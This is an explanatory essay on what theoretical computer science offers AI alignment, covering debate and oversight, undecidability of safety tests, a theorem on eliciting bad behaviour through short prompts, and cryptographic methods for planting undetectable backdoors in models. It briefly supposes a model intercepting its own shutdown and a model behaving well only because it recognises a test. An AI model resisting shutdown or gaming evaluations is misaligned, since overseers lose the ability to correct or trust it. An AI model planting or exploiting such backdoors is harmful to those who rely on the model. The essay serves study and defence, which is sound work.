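# What theoretical computer science has and has not delivered for aligning AI systems

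## What theoretical computer science studies and what alignment asks of it

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what algorithms can and cannot do, and of how much time, memory or data they need. AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not test. Paul Christiano, who has worked in both fields, described an aligned system more simply in an interview with Filan (2021) as one that tries to do what you want it to do. Since about 2018, a small number of theorists have asked whether their tools can help. Most of what developers know about alignment comes from experiments on existing models. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson raised the worry that methods supported only by experiments may stop working on a system far more capable than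 any that researchers have experimented on. A theorem holds however capable the system is, provided the system meets the theorem's assumptions.

### When people cannot judge the work

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, so the method depends on how well people can judge the answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. In the first group, a person can show the machine what to do, as in labelling an image. In the second, a person cannot do the task but can recognise success. Few people could control the joints of an oddly built robot to make it do a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In the third, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, even with an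 explanation attached.

Christiano gave an example of this last situation in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design without understanding the argument, or refuse and give up many things the system might have done for them.

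A real case arose in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that a computer proof checker had certified the proof and that apparently no human yet understood it. The checker could judge this proof, but no such checker exists for research advice or a company's strategy. Researchers call the search for ways a weaker judge could supervise a system whose work the judge cannot check unaided scalable oversight.

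### Solving, checking and remembering

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size *n* of its input. They call it efficient if the time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³. Sorting a list of names is efficient, but trying every subset of the list is not, because the number of subsets is 2ⁿ. For 100 names, that is about 10³⁰, while *n*² is 10,000. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some efficient algorithm answers.

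The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that an efficient algorithm can check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed list of 300 people by looking at only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying all the groups. Even in a network of a million people, the number of groups of 300 has more than a thousand digits.

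The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most theorists believe the answer is no, but the problem remains open after a year in which AI systems settled many related ones. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that theorists had treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) judged that none of the 372 problems OpenAI had announced solving the month before brought a solution to P versus NP any closer.

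Irving and colleagues used P as an analogy for tasks that a person can demonstrate, and NP for tasks that a person can only judge. The analogy is loose. In machine learning, recognising a good picture of a cat is easier than producing one, but Aaronson pointed out in *OpenAI!* that the gap is much smaller than the exponential gap theorists expect for the hardest NP problems.

A larger class, PSPACE, contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers of up to *n* bits. An algorithm can test each candidate, add one to a running total if it is prime, erase its working and move on. This takes at least 2ⁿ steps, but the total never needs more than about *n* bits. PSPACE matters to alignment because the idealised form of debate, in which two AI systems argue before a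 weaker judge, can settle every question in it.

### Reductions and hardness

Theorists compare problems by translating one into another, which they call a reduction. Suppose someone wants to find 300 people in a network who are all strangers to one another. They could redraw the network so that every pair of friends becomes a pair of strangers and every pair of strangers becomes a pair of friends. Any 300 mutual friends in the new network are 300 mutual strangers in the old one, so a fast method for finding mutual friends would also give a fast method for finding mutual strangers. It follows that if finding mutual strangers is hard, finding mutual friends must be hard too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it.

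NP-hardness is a worst-case claim. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but typical inputs may still be easy. An average-case claim concerns typical inputs from a stated distribution, and the difficulty can depend heavily on the distribution. For example, a large whole number picked at random has 2 as a factor half the time, but no published method for ordinary computers efficiently factors the product of two large random primes. The distinction matters for AI because, as Aaronson noted in the 2025 talk, it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. That worst-case result does not establish how hard the question is for networks that ordinary training produces.

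Cryptographers need average-case hardness, since a scheme that is hard to break only for rare keys is useless. Nobody can yet prove the hardness they need, so they adopt a hardness assumption, such as the belief that no efficient algorithm factors a product of two large random primes. They then prove by reduction that anyone who broke their scheme could also solve the hard problem. The resulting theorem is conditional, so if the assumption is false, the theorem is still true but no longer shows that the scheme is secure.

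Assumptions do fail, and some were refuted or called into doubt in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had led researchers to weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, mentions in a footnote that OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes time exponential in the number of its variables. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) called the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence should rest on surviving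 scrutiny, and that AI adds to the scrutiny.

The record so far gives both some support. CIRG's main subject was a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic symmetry. The same body of research strengthened the case for lattices without that symmetry. The attack also shows that growth rates can mislead. The number of quantum operations it needs grows far more slowly than an exponential, yet against the smallest keys in current standards it would need many more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Anyone using a theorem about AI that relies on a hardness assumption likewise needs to check whether the assumption still stands and whether the theorem takes hold at sizes that will arise in practice.

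### What an inspector cannot see

Two objects are computationally indistinguishable if they differ but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. Take a generator that stretches a secret key of 128 random bits into a million bits. Its output is far from random, because at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings can ever appear. The generator is nonetheless good if, for every efficient test *D*, the quantity

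|Pr[*D*(generated string) = 1] − Pr[*D*(truly random string) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key grows. Someone with unlimited time could try every key and see the difference. Nobody else can.

Obfuscation applies the idea to programs. To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it behaves as before but its workings are unreadable. The version that theorists use most, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs of equal size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten forms apart. For example, one program might compute (*x* + 1)² and another, padded to the same length, *x*² + 2*x* + 1. After obfuscation, a reader with the full code cannot tell which of the two it came from.

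This matters for AI because inspectors may have different levels of access to a model. Those with black-box access can only ask it questions, while those with white-box access can also read its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading the weights should help, and much safety research depends on that. But Aaronson expects that, in the worst case, cryptography could hide some facts about a network's behaviour from anyone who reads its weights. The obvious thing to hide is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs someone has prepared using a secret.

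### Trusting an answer without redoing the work

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier. The prover can convince the verifier of true statements but almost never of false ones. Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that differ only in colour. The verifier hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees the colours is always right. A prover who sees no difference has to guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be confident that the balls differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

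The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. The result seems well suited to AI oversight. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), frames the problem in nearly these terms. It asks when a trusted verifier with limited computing power can solve tasks by interacting with a stronger, untrusted prover. But the theorem applies only to mathematical statements, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". Aaronson suggested that finding it might be 90 per cent of the problem.

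Learning theory offers statistical confidence rather than proof. Its central quantity is sample complexity, the number of examples or human judgements needed to reach a stated accuracy with stated confidence. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and a model handles all of them properly. The tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than one such prompt in a thousand, because a model that failed more often would pass all 3,000 less than one time in twenty. This conclusion applies to later prompts only if they come from the same source. Aaronson regards alignment as largely a problem of what happens when they do not, since a model might behave well because it recognises a test, and existing theorems help little with prompts unlike those in training.

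Formal verification again aims for certainty. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of the property they want, and produce a proof, usually checked by a computer, that the system meets it. Writing the specification is difficult. If the specification for a sorting program says only that "the output is in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The engineer must add that the output contains exactly the items of the input. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) similarly argues that a machine-checked proof in AI-written mathematics depends heavily on how someone phrased the theorem, and that checking the phrasing often takes a human expert.

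### How the two fields met

Much of the exchange between the fields began with Paul Christiano. As an undergraduate at MIT, he wrote a course project that grew into a joint paper with Aaronson on quantum money. He then did a doctorate in the theory group at Berkeley. (Aaronson gives its subject as quantum computing, Filan as learning theory.) His interest in AI risk dates from his student years. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records a conversation that the organization filed under risks from advanced AI. Christiano went on to OpenAI, where he wrote the 2018 debate paper with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei and later ran the language model alignment team. He says in *AMA* that he left mainly because he wanted to do more theoretical work. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

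Aaronson followed this former student into the field in 2022, taking a leave at OpenAI that was planned for one year but lasted two. Aaronson had long kept the subject at a distance, and later told Filan why. A science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, so that something external can show researchers when they are wrong, and for decades alignment had neither. Language models had now supplied the data, and OpenAI hoped for the theory. Its safety researchers were more enthusiastic about complexity theory than Aaronson was, and wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could help people verify a powerful AI. Aaronson's answer in 2022 was "maybe, on some level". In late 2025 Aaronson still had no systematic account of what theory could do for alignment, only separate problems where it had helped or plausibly might.

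### What would count as delivering

We can sort these results into three grades by their influence. The top grade is for results that changed how developers train, test or release AI systems. Aaronson's method for watermarking the text of language models is a candidate, since Google DeepMind uses something very similar in its Gemini models. The middle grade is for results that changed what researchers try or what they rule out. The debate paper belongs at least in this grade, since UK AISI's agenda lists several successor protocols and a page of open problems about them. The bottom grade is for results with no visible effect outside theory, though some of these may have had effects we can't see, because companies don't publish everything they do. A result's grade can also change over time. Pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to imitate random choices, were pure theory in the 1980s,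 and Aaronson's watermark relies on one.

A theorem can be true and still get a low grade because its assumptions may not hold in practice. For example, a theorem about oversight might assume that a human judge's mistakes are independent, but UK AISI warns in its agenda that human biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges, so consulting more judges may not cancel them out. A theorem may also depend on a quantity that nobody can measure. Some guarantees for debate require several independent pieces of evidence for a claim, and UK AISI lists how to tell in practice whether evidence is independent as an open question in the same agenda.

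Or the theorem may establish a property close to the one that matters. Suppose developers hide a shutdown command in a model so that no efficient search of the weights could find it, even a search by the model itself. Aaronson observed that the model could still wrap itself in code that intercepts and overrides anything resembling a shutdown, without ever learning the command. The off switch would then fail even though the proof that nobody can find the command is correct.

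## Proofs that no general safety test can exist

Suppose a regulator wanted a test that reads the code of any AI system and always correctly determines whether the system will ever cause harm. No such test can exist, however much computing power the regulator has. The proof is short and needs no hardness assumption. People dispute how much it implies about the AI systems that people actually build.

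### From halting to harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts or runs forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will halt and halting if the prediction is that it will loop. The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist. Theorists call a question undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly.

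Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended this to harm by a reduction. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if that run ever ends, does something that harms people. The isolated run hurts nobody, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = TRUE if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

A perfect test for harm would therefore also be a perfect test for halting, which Turing proved impossible. For example, *T* might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Judging HaltHarm would then require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

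The same argument works for almost any behaviour, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. Write φₓ for the function that program *x* computes, and let *P* be a set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program *x*, whether φₓ belongs to *P*. The theorem concerns what a program computes, not how its code looks, so an algorithm can still check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. Alfonseca and colleagues also applied the theorem to intelligence, and concluded that people might not know when a superintelligent machine had arrived.

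Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, and harm may not be such a property, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes the 2021 paper on related grounds, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral. The HaltHarm reduction still works despite this objection as long as at least one action is certain to do harm.

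### Every program, or one program

The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. This is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

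It can be possible to prove that a program will halt even when nobody can predict its inputs. Suppose a program starts with two positive whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and repeats a step as long as both are above zero. At each step, a user chooses whether the program subtracts 1 from *x* and adds 1 to *y*, or just subtracts 1 from *y*. Either choice lowers 2*x* + *y* by exactly 1, and this quantity can never fall below zero, so the program must halt. If both numbers start at 5, it halts within 15 steps. This argument covers every starting point and every sequence of choices without running the program. In 1949, Turing proposed this way of proving that programs halt, 13 years after he showed that no method works for all of them.

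The theorem also doesn't rule out a test that sometimes answers "unknown". A test that always gave this answer would never be wrong, but it would be useless, so a test's usefulness depends on how often it answers "unknown". Tools that check whether programs halt do so rarely enough to be useful on real software such as Windows device drivers. Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate tests are possible, but wrote that even in the best case such a test would have a small, positive error rate. (An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), lacks this concession.) Even the concession is too pessimistic, because a test that may answer "unknown" need not make any errors.

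Alfonseca and colleagues gave the five-state busy beaver problem as an example of a hard case, and it has since been solved. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before it halts, among all halting programs of a given size on a very simple machine. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every size. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs had resisted every attempt to prove that they run forever. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur researchers settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and larger sizes may keep requiring new ideas.

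Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw the objection about particular programs. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and so dismissed formal verification as limited to narrow uses such as train scheduling. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either.

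The assumption also doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe in some respect. Consider an interpreter that runs any program a user gives it but has no instruction for sending data over a network. No algorithm can decide which of those programs will halt, but a reader of the interpreter's code can verify that none of them will send anything. The example is limited because, like the 2021 proof, it treats harm as a single named operation, while a capable AI might do harm through a series of innocent-looking actions. Defining harm precisely enough to prove its absence is a specification problem, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

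Developers could also refuse to run any program that does not come with a proof of safety. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that a powerful AI should find the proof and a small program should check it. People would then need to understand only the specification and the checker, which might be a few hundred lines long. Nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, because a program without a proof does not run.

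### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A program with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. If it runs for longer than 2ᴹ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a program, by running it for 2ᴹ steps and checking whether it has stopped. But with only 300 bits of memory, the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

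*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to neural networks. A network that takes a fixed-size input and performs a fixed number of operations always halts, so if the input has *L* bits, one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. This would take far too much computation for a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Faster methods exist for some networks, but the general problem is NP-hard.

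They also describe a way around this drawback. A judge program inspects each output as the network produces it and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, so no one has to verify the network. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the whole difficulty into writing the judge.

Agents reopen the question. An agent runs a model in a loop, feeding its outputs back in along with new information, and the loop may have no guaranteed end. The judge may also have approved each output separately without considering what they add up to. Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A counter outside the model can enforce this. They also suggest giving the system a goal of the form

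*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the safer choice, because the formula guarantees an end only if the system really does pursue *U*, and making a system pursue the intended goal is the alignment problem over again. Nor is halting necessary for a proof of safety. A traffic-light controller should run indefinitely, and engineers can still prove that it never shows green in both directions.

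The most developed recent version of the impossibility argument is *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), which is partly a reply to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, though the check may be intractable. But an AI that rewrites itself might become any of infinitely many finite systems, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because someone would then have to verify the supervisor.

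These theorems, too, are about all systems at once, whereas a designer can choose the rules under which one system may rewrite itself. Suppose a fixed checker, which the AI cannot alter, blocks every new version that lacks a valid proof of safety. Then every version that runs is safe, provided the specification is right, and nobody has to predict what the system will become. But the checker will also block some safe rewrites, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that its rules cannot prove all of them safe. Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code among several containment methods and argues that each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. Read that way, the result describes a trade-off for designers, which is a weaker and more useful claim than saying that such systems are "unverifiable".

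### Behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove

Developers rarely attempt proofs about language models. They train a model until bad behaviour becomes rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used probability theory to ask how much protection this gives. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and judge a model by the average score of what it writes. They then treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

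*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊,

where *P*₋ behaves badly, *P*₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. Training may make α tiny.

The theorem needs two conditions. The average score of *P*₋ must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever text came before. The components must also remain distinguishable: in text drawn from *P*₋, the logarithm of how much likelier each new sentence is under *P*₋ than under *P*₊ must average more than some β > 0. Under these conditions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

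(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. The text of a prompt is evidence about which component is at work, and each sentence can multiply the odds in favour of *P*₋ by about *e*^β. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, seven are enough. The required length grows as α shrinks, so a limit on prompt length could protect a model in theory. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log *n*)/β sentences to the required length.

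Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so they used a copy they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in for *P*₋. For one behaviour, agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20. The chat model began to behave badly after a few sentences, close to the three that their fitted curve predicted. β was about a fifth as large in the version without feedback training, and they conjectured that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

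Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem needs a bad component that stays bad after every possible text. A model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, regardless of what came before, has no such component. Training has made the behaviour rare without removing it, but no prompt makes it more likely, so the theorem does not apply. The claim in the paper's summary about "any behavior that has a finite probability" is therefore true only within the paper's framework. Real models do seem to contain something like persistent personas. The experiment supports this, but it used stand-ins and covered only two behaviours in one family of models.

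Wolf and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They score single sentences, although some harm shows only in a long answer, and they assume that a correct score always exists. Their construction needs access to *P*₋, which nobody has, but their experiment suggests that this lack of access is weak protection. The theorem also covers only a model with frozen weights and no other controls while it runs. A developer can add a separate filter, although theorems based on cryptography limit what filters can do.

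### How people have used the theorems

The publicity for the 2021 paper went well beyond its theorem. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, but the text makes the narrower claim that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm. Manuel Alfonseca was more modest about the result, which he thought would be "just a theoretical exercise" if AI never reached human level (Yuan 2021). CSER wrote its reply because popular summaries had presented the paper as a refutation of safe design.

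Versions of the argument still circulate online. A commenter on *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed readers to Forrest Landry's use of Rice's theorem and admitted that it needed more explanation. On LessWrong, *design implement and verify* responds to the claim that "friendliness" is undecidable by noting that "adds 2 numbers" is undecidable too, though programmers write code that adds two numbers every day.

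Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue from results by Turing and Gödel that perfect alignment is unattainable. They propose a population of competing AI agents with different goals, so that none can dominate. They had models debate ten ethical topics and found more varied opinions among open models than among proprietary ones. This experiment measures how easily models change their stated views, not whether the resulting mixture is safe. The undecidability proof also gives no reason to prefer their proposal, because a group of interacting agents is itself a program, so Rice's theorem applies to it too.

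*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) overstates the theorem by claiming that guarantees of aligned behaviour "can never be total", but it also suggests a good exercise that uses the theorem more carefully. Students look for products whose advertised abilities, taken literally, would require deciding a property of arbitrary programs. A company's claim that its scanner can detect every unsafe AI model would be an example, but a claim to have proved one property of one model would not.

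Programming languages are the clearest case of design following from these limits. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes how compilers use type systems, which restrict the form of programs so that some properties can be decided before a program runs. Programmers accept that the compiler will reject some harmless programs. In AI, the equivalent ideas are still proposals. Deployed language models stop after a fixed number of steps, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block harmful outputs much as Melo and colleagues' judge would, but both features predate the paper by Melo and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues recommended controlling models from the inside as they run, citing methods other researchers had already developed. No AI developer appears to have credited a design decision to any of these theorems.

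A limit that developers could compare their results with might have more effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) looks for the best result that any training algorithm could achieve with a given reward and starting model. A developer who knew that limit could tell whether a better algorithm is worth looking for, or whether only a different reward or starting model would help.

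## Proofs that a hidden backdoor can escape detection

The undecidability theorems rule out a test that is right about every program, but they leave open whether inspectors could find a fault that someone has hidden in a particular model. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard hardness assumptions, a dishonest trainer can sometimes build a model with a backdoor that no efficient inspection will reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions and proofs.

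"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have built in a backdoor that lets anyone who knows a secret get an application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested. These alterations almost never occur by chance, so tests on ordinary applications will not reveal the backdoor.

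### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor in this sense consists of two algorithms. One trains a model and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if the backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from those that some honest training algorithm produces. Black-box undetectability requires this only against tests that query the model. White-box undetectability is much stronger because the tests may also read the architecture and every weight.

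Goldwasser and colleagues also call a backdoor non-replicable if someone who sees many altered inputs, even for applications of their own choosing, becomes no better at producing new ones. A fixed password that works on every application is replicable, since anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

### A lock that only the trainer can open

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can forge a signature on a new message, even given signatures on many others.

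The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. Any input on which the original and altered models disagree must therefore contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can find a difference by querying the models. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because a tester who made a new input that triggers it would have forged another signature.

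The construction works for any model whose inputs can hold a digital signature. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. Nearly all cryptography requires the same assumption.

White-box access helps here because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature checker, so someone reading the weights might recognise it and reject the model. But even that reader could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

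A backdoor can also be made to survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. A small change to any one weight can spoil at most one copy, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. However, an inspector who reads the weights would notice the three identical copies.

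### Hiding the key in the random numbers

The white-box result covers a simpler kind of model, which computes many random features of its input and then learns how to weigh them:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) ).

Each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, *bᵢ* is a random shift, and ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts only the weights *wᵢ*.

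The dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, except in drawing the *gᵢ*. They look Gaussian, but for a secret vector *s*, every ⟨*gᵢ*, *s*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input therefore moves each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the classification. (The proof assumes that the trained model leaves a small margin around its decision boundary.)

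The two kinds of model differ only in their *gᵢ*, so anyone who could distinguish the models could also distinguish the doctored *gᵢ* from genuine Gaussian ones. Earlier work had shown that telling these apart is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. The theorem assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. A similar construction, for a more common type of network with one hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of finding a set of nodes, all connected to one another, that someone has hidden in a random graph.

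A customer could specify the data and the algorithm, demand proof that the company used them, and still receive a model with a backdoor if the company chose the random numbers. This backdoor is easy to copy because its key is the same vector *s* every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can find *s* by subtraction. Ordinary networks also train the layers that this model leaves random, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could survive that training.

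### The consequence for certifying robustness

Researchers would like to certify that a given classifier has no adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. If a training algorithm always produced such robust classifiers, someone with an undetectable backdoor for it could produce classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the two kinds apart. An efficient certifier that approved 99 per cent of the robust classifiers would therefore also approve 99 per cent of the fragile ones, to within a negligible difference.

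For certifiers that only query a model, this argument covers every training algorithm, including future ones. For certifiers that read the weights, it covers only algorithms for which someone has a white-box backdoor. The argument also assumes that the certifier has access only to the finished model. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and ask for an interactive proof that the company used them. Producing the proof would take the company considerably more work than honest training does. It would also help only customers who know which algorithm they want, and many hire a company because they don't know which one to use.

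A later discovery weakens the white-box case. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key gives the trainer no advantage over outsiders. Because honestly trained and backdoored models are indistinguishable, the outsider's method must also work on the honestly trained ones. Those models were therefore never robust to such changes, so the construction does not produce a robust classifier and a non-robust one that looks the same.

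### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth by changing what counts as an honest model. The paper assumes that every trainer obfuscates a network before releasing it, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The trainer turns the network into a circuit of logic gates, applies indistinguishability obfuscation, and turns the result back into a network.

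The proof uses a generator *G* that stretches a 128-bit secret into 256 bits that look random. The first step adds a rule to the honest program that hands over control if *G*, applied to a certain part of the input, gives *r*, a truly random 256-bit string. At most one such string in 2¹²⁸ is an output of *G*, so almost certainly no input can trigger the rule. The program then behaves as it did before, and obfuscation hides the rule. The second step replaces *r* with *G*(*s*) for a secret *s*. No efficient algorithm can detect the replacement, but anyone who knows *s* can now trigger the rule. Adding a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable.

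The 2022 paper had warned that indistinguishability obfuscation alone would not make a backdoored network look like an ordinary one. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the backdoored network with an obfuscated honest one. Their theorem does not cover a customer who refuses obfuscated networks, and refusing them would be easy, since this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. They call their constructions purely theoretical. They also describe a version for language models in which the wording of a prompt carries the secret, for example through a pattern of typing errors. This version assumes a reliable way of hiding bits in text, and they leave open the question of non-replicability for language models.

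### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

The backdoors described so far would be visible to an inspector with unlimited time. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors without this limitation for a class of deep networks. In these networks, the first layer multiplies the input, a list of *n* whole numbers from a limited range, by a random Gaussian matrix *A* with *m* rows, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. Training never changes this layer. There can be any number of later layers, but they must roughly preserve the distances between their inputs.

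This backdoor does something quite different from approving a loan on command. It makes two inputs that differ substantially produce almost the same output. The trainer knows a vector *z*, whose entries are all +1 or −1, for which *Az* is nearly zero. For any input *x*,

*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*,

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for *x* + *z* as for *x*. In a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match, this could cause a false match. But the trainer cannot use it to choose what the network outputs.

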